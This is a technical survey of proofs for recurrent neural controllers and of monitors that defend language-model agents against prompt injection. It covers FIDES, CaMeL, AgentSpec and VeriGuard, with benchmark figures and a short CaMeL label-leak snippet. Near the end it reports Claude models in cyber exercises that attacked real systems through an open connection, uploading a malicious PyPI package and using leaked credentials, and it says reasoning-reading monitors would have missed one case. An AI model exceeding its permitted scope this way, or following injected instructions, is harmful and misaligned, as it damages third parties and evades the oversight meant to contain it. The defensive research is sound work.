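This leaves room for serious failures. Suppose each random sequence has a 1 percent chance of stopping before each further symbol. Only about 0.004 percent of the sequences reach 1,000 symbols, so a network that fails on every sequence that long could still pass. The sequences a controller meets in a closed loop may also differ greatly from the random ones. Khmelnitsky and colleagues left closed loops to future work. Applying their method there would first require sorting sensor readings into a finite set of symbols, and the network might act differently on two readings with the same symbol.

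Any finite set of answers is consistent with a network that fails on some longer sequence, so more queries alone cannot prove that a learned automaton matches the network. They could if the network were known to behave like an automaton with at most N states, because any difference from a learned automaton with n states would then show up on some sequence shorter than n + N. For most trained networks, nobody knows a useful N.

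A proof could instead assign a region of memory values to each state of the learned automaton. Using one copy of the network, a solver would check that every step from one region ends in the region assigned to the automaton's next state. That condition is an inductive invariant over neurons, so the proof would again need the weights, but the automaton could be used to choose the form of the invariant.

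### Recurrent controllers since 2025

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* reports proofs that hold for unlimited time. One task is to balance a pole on a cart. The networks receive the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds, so they must rely on memory for any information about motion. The pole's angle must never exceed a limit, and the cart must stay within 1 unit of the centre.

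The method searches in two ways for an invariant over combinations of the plant's state and the network's memory. The first search starts from the initial combinations and adds their successors until nothing new appears. The second starts from all combinations, reachable or not, and computes which ones are possible after one step, two steps and so on. If all the combinations possible after some number of steps meet the limits, so will those at every later step, and only the earlier steps of real runs need a separate check. Either search may run forever because the general problem is undecidable.

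The paper reports proofs for a network with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons at all four angle limits, from π/40 to π/10, in 5 to 12 seconds each. A network with one layer of 16 neurons failed at every limit. For a network with one layer of 32 neurons, the method found a proof at π/40 in 41 seconds but timed out at two looser limits, although the π/40 proof also covers them.

Three of the proofs for the two-layer network are hard to reconcile with the paper's description. They come from the search over all combinations, which stopped after one step, yet the cart's stated range extends 4.8 units from the centre. These three proofs may depend on narrower ranges than the paper gives. All the proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's equations.

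*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyzes systems in which one recurrent network is the controller and another models the plant. Its method computes exactly which states the system can reach after a given number of steps, and which starting states lead to a given target. Each neuron that could be either on or off adds a two-way choice to the description of these sets. If the user limits the number of choices, the method uses looser bounds for some neurons. A guarantee from this method covers the model of the plant, so it applies to the real plant only if the model's error is accounted for.

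Both works tested or analysed ReLU networks. The definitions in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* also cover LSTMs, a widely used recurrent design, and state-space models such as Mamba, which update a fixed-size memory by a different rule, but the paper's experiments include neither. Attention-based controllers, which look back at stored past inputs instead of compressing them into one list of numbers, fit these definitions only if the number of stored inputs has a fixed limit. A search of arXiv for work since January 2025 on verifying state-space models found one relevant paper, *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025). It studies how hard it is to decide whether such a model accepts any input, and describes formal verification of these models as "largely unexplored". The search did not cover LSTM controllers or attention-based memory, so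 proofs for those may exist.

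## Language-model agents and their tool calls

In a language-model agent, a large language model reads text and chooses calls to tools, which are functions that send email, fetch web pages, run code or move money. The result of each call is added to the text the model reads before choosing the next one. This text, called the context, is the controller's memory. Large language models have billions of parameters, far too many for the closed-loop proofs that worked on small neural networks for aircraft. Proofs in this field therefore assume the model may make any call, and a separate program, the monitor, determines which calls take effect.

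The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page and the model follows it as if the user had given it.

### A small automaton in front of the tools

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes a monitor by a state, a function that permits or blocks each call in that state, and a function that updates the state afterwards. A simple monitor for an agent that reads email needs two states:

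- *Clean.* The monitor permits every call. When the agent reads an email, the state changes to exposed.
- *Exposed.* The monitor blocks every call that could send data out, including fetching a web page, because a web address can carry data. The state never changes back.

To prove that no data leaves after the agent has read an email, we use the invariant "if the agent has read an email, the state is exposed". It holds at the start, when the agent has read nothing, and every call preserves it. The proof covers any call that any model could make, so it doesn't refer to the model's neurons and still holds if the model is replaced. But it requires every call to pass through the monitor, and it doesn't show that the agent finishes its task, since a monitor that blocked every call would satisfy the same property.

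The block has to start early enough. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up the right to send messages, an instruction hidden in the email can make it send the secret before the block starts. Dongol proves that removing the relevant tools when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restoring them, prevents injections from leaking anything beyond what an agent would leak if it ran the same plan under the same monitor but never obeyed untrusted text. For example, if an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so it doesn't count as an added leak.

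This theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a model that decides when to obey based on a secret, so the "arbitrary calls" it allows are still restricted. The simpler invariant about the exposed state needs neither assumption.

### Rules and verified policy code

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing monitors. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before a money transfer (the trigger), if the recipient is not a family member (the check), the agent must ask the user to confirm (the response).

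Hand-written rules were tested on three kinds of agent. A code agent given 750 risky instructions tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Another 58 did not contain the fault that the instruction had asked for, so the rules caught about 91 percent of the remaining 364. Human reviewers then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless. The rules reduced a household robot's completion of hazardous tasks from up to 79 percent in a category to zero, and its success on safe tasks from 59 to 54 percent. With the rules, a simulated car obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating a rule's check took under 3 milliseconds, while a typical run of the code agent took 25 seconds.

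Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model stopped 87 percent of the risky code and five of the eight traffic violations. One of these rules stopped the robot from pouring anything, including water onto a houseplant.

AgentSpec enforces rules without proving that they are right. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof. A language model turns a plain-English request into a Python function that permits or blocks actions, together with conditions that the function must satisfy. The program verifier Nagini then tries to prove that the postconditions hold when the function ends if the preconditions hold when it starts. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises its code.

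On a benchmark of attacks against agents, 50 to 64 percent succeeded without a defence, depending on the language model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. Agents protected by VeriGuard still completed 57 to 85 percent of their tasks. In a test of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard classified every request correctly.

It is unclear how much the proof contributed. Asking a language model directly whether each action broke the rules also stopped every attack, although the agents then completed only 40 to 68 percent of their tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The proof also covers only the function, not the language model that reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments at run time. If that model extracts the wrong recipient, the verified code checks the wrong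 one.

The response to a violation also affects how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. With one model, ending the task stopped all attacks, but the agent completed no tasks. Explaining the violation and asking for a new plan let the agent complete 62 percent of tasks, but 12 percent of attacks succeeded. Blocking the offending tool call as well stopped all attacks, and the agent completed 63 percent of tasks.

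### Two identical calls

Suppose a user types a lawyer's address and asks the agent to send a contract there. In another run, the user asks only for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a hidden instruction to send the contract to the same address. Both runs produce the call

send_file("contract.pdf", "kim@example.com")

The rule is that recipients must come from the user. A monitor that observes only the call must treat both runs the same, so it either blocks the user's own request or permits the attack. If it permits the legitimate call, then by the existence criterion from the braking-car example, no invariant over the call's content alone can prove the rule.

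The two-state monitor, extended to web pages, distinguishes these runs because it records whether the agent has read a page. But it stores only one bit for the whole conversation, so it may block a legitimate call if the user types the address and also asks for a summary of a page.

Labelling each value is more precise. The address is labelled "trusted" in the first run and "untrusted" in the second, and the monitor permits the call only if the recipient is labelled "trusted". The label is a history variable because it records where the value came from and attaching it doesn't change the value. The invariant is that every value labelled "trusted" depends only on trusted sources. The monitor reads the label, so the label must exist in the running system, like the number stored by the two-door robot.

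### How FIDES and CaMeL use labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent whose tools label the data they return. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When a step combines several values, the result is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cai may read one document and Ben, Cai and Dee another, only Ben and Cai may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, a policy can require that the decision to make the call depend only on trusted data and that every recipient be allowed to read the data sent.

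It is hard to tell which part of a language model's context influenced its output. The safe choice is to give the output the combined labels of the whole context, but then one untrusted message makes every later call untrusted. When Costa and colleagues turned on the label checks, an ordinary agent's success rate on tasks in the messaging program Slack fell from 93 to 20 percent.

FIDES reduces this loss by storing untrusted text in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to a tool, and FIDES then inserts the text with its label. The decision to send a message can therefore be trusted even when the message is not. If the agent needs information from the text, it can query a second language model that has no tools. A policy may let the first model receive a yes-or-no answer, because one bit is unlikely to carry an instruction.

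CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, sets the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one language model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short Python program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Policy functions check these labels at every tool call.

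For example, a plan might read the messages in a channel, have the second model find Bob's email address in them, and then send a message to that address. An injection cannot add a step to the plan, but it can make the second model return the attacker's address. Because that address comes from untrusted text, a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call.

Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before it runs. Their tool turns the plan into a finite graph that records the position in the plan and facts such as "the recipient is untrusted" or "the user has confirmed". The graph is a predicate abstraction whose predicates include labels and history. It ignores the conditions on loops and branches, so the tool can reject safe plans. If the model checker nuXmv finds a path that breaks a policy, the planning model receives the path and revises the plan. The tool reproduced 22 of 28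 CaMeL policies. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a file.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks hidden in the data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with recent models. *SPA* (2026) tests another agent that plans first and checks labels.

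| System and model | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2, banking (Garby and colleagues) | 67% | 38% | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5, banking (Garby and colleagues) | 71% | 38% | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |
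| SPA (*SPA*) | 53% | 29% | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 |

The FIDES percentages are averages over the four task groups, and its attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly. In the same test, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks.

Most attacks on CaMeL fail even with its checks off, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the plan for the user's task contains none of the calls the attacker needs. The checks therefore stop the last few attacks, and almost half of the completed tasks are lost. The FIDES result also benefited from knowledge of the attacks, since Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it.

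The loss in completed tasks depends on the policy. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent with AgentDojo's built-in tool filter completed 84 percent of its tasks. Adding the FIDES policy reduced this to 33 percent, and a different policy, based on the origin of data, reduced it to 62.5 percent. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a model's output, so that the output inherits fewer labels. Under a policy like that of FIDES, none of 34 attack calls got through.

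Garby and colleagues let the planning model mark selected data as trusted, but only before it has seen any outside data. Their agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced, so a label could stop the attack only by also blocking the user's task.

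### A leak without a secret label

Labels can also miss information that travels through a program's choices. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL that works like this:

```
tmp = True; rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, tmp becomes false and gets a secret label. The third line then does nothing, so rich stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, rich becomes false and no email goes out. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is above the threshold, although rich never carries a secret label. Its label stays public because labels record only the assignments made in one run, and this leak depends on an assignment that the run skipped.

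FIDES does not rule out such leaks either. Its theorem covers the direct flow of secret data into a call, but not what an attacker can infer from which calls the agent makes. Noninterference, a stronger guarantee, requires that runs with different secrets look the same to the attacker. Garby and colleagues prove a version of it in Lean for every program in their agent language. Their version accounts for the model's randomness but does not cover leaks through whether a program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the language model, so it applies to the code that runs.

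### Wrong rules, labels and environments

All these guarantees depend on the rules. *APPA* (2026) tested two versions of FIDES on a newer benchmark, and in one setting 5 to 31 percent of attacks succeeded. These figures apply to the policies tested, and a stricter policy might stop more attacks.

The labels must also be correct. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant text that a monitor treats as a genuine directory entry, which makes an untrusted address look legitimate. This attack can work without fooling the language model. Garby and colleagues found that when an untrusted value was inserted into fixed text, CaMeL labelled the result as trusted.

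The proof's model of the environment can also be wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

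In the terms used for physical systems, the open connection was unmeasured plant state. If a monitor had permitted attacks on every reachable machine, assuming that all of them belonged to the exercise, a proof of its safety could have held for the simulation but not for the real network. A monitor that permitted connections only to listed machines would not need that assumption, but every connection would have to pass through the monitor.

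In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. The September assessment revised this explanation. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the signs of a real network clearer, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

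Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, but monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.
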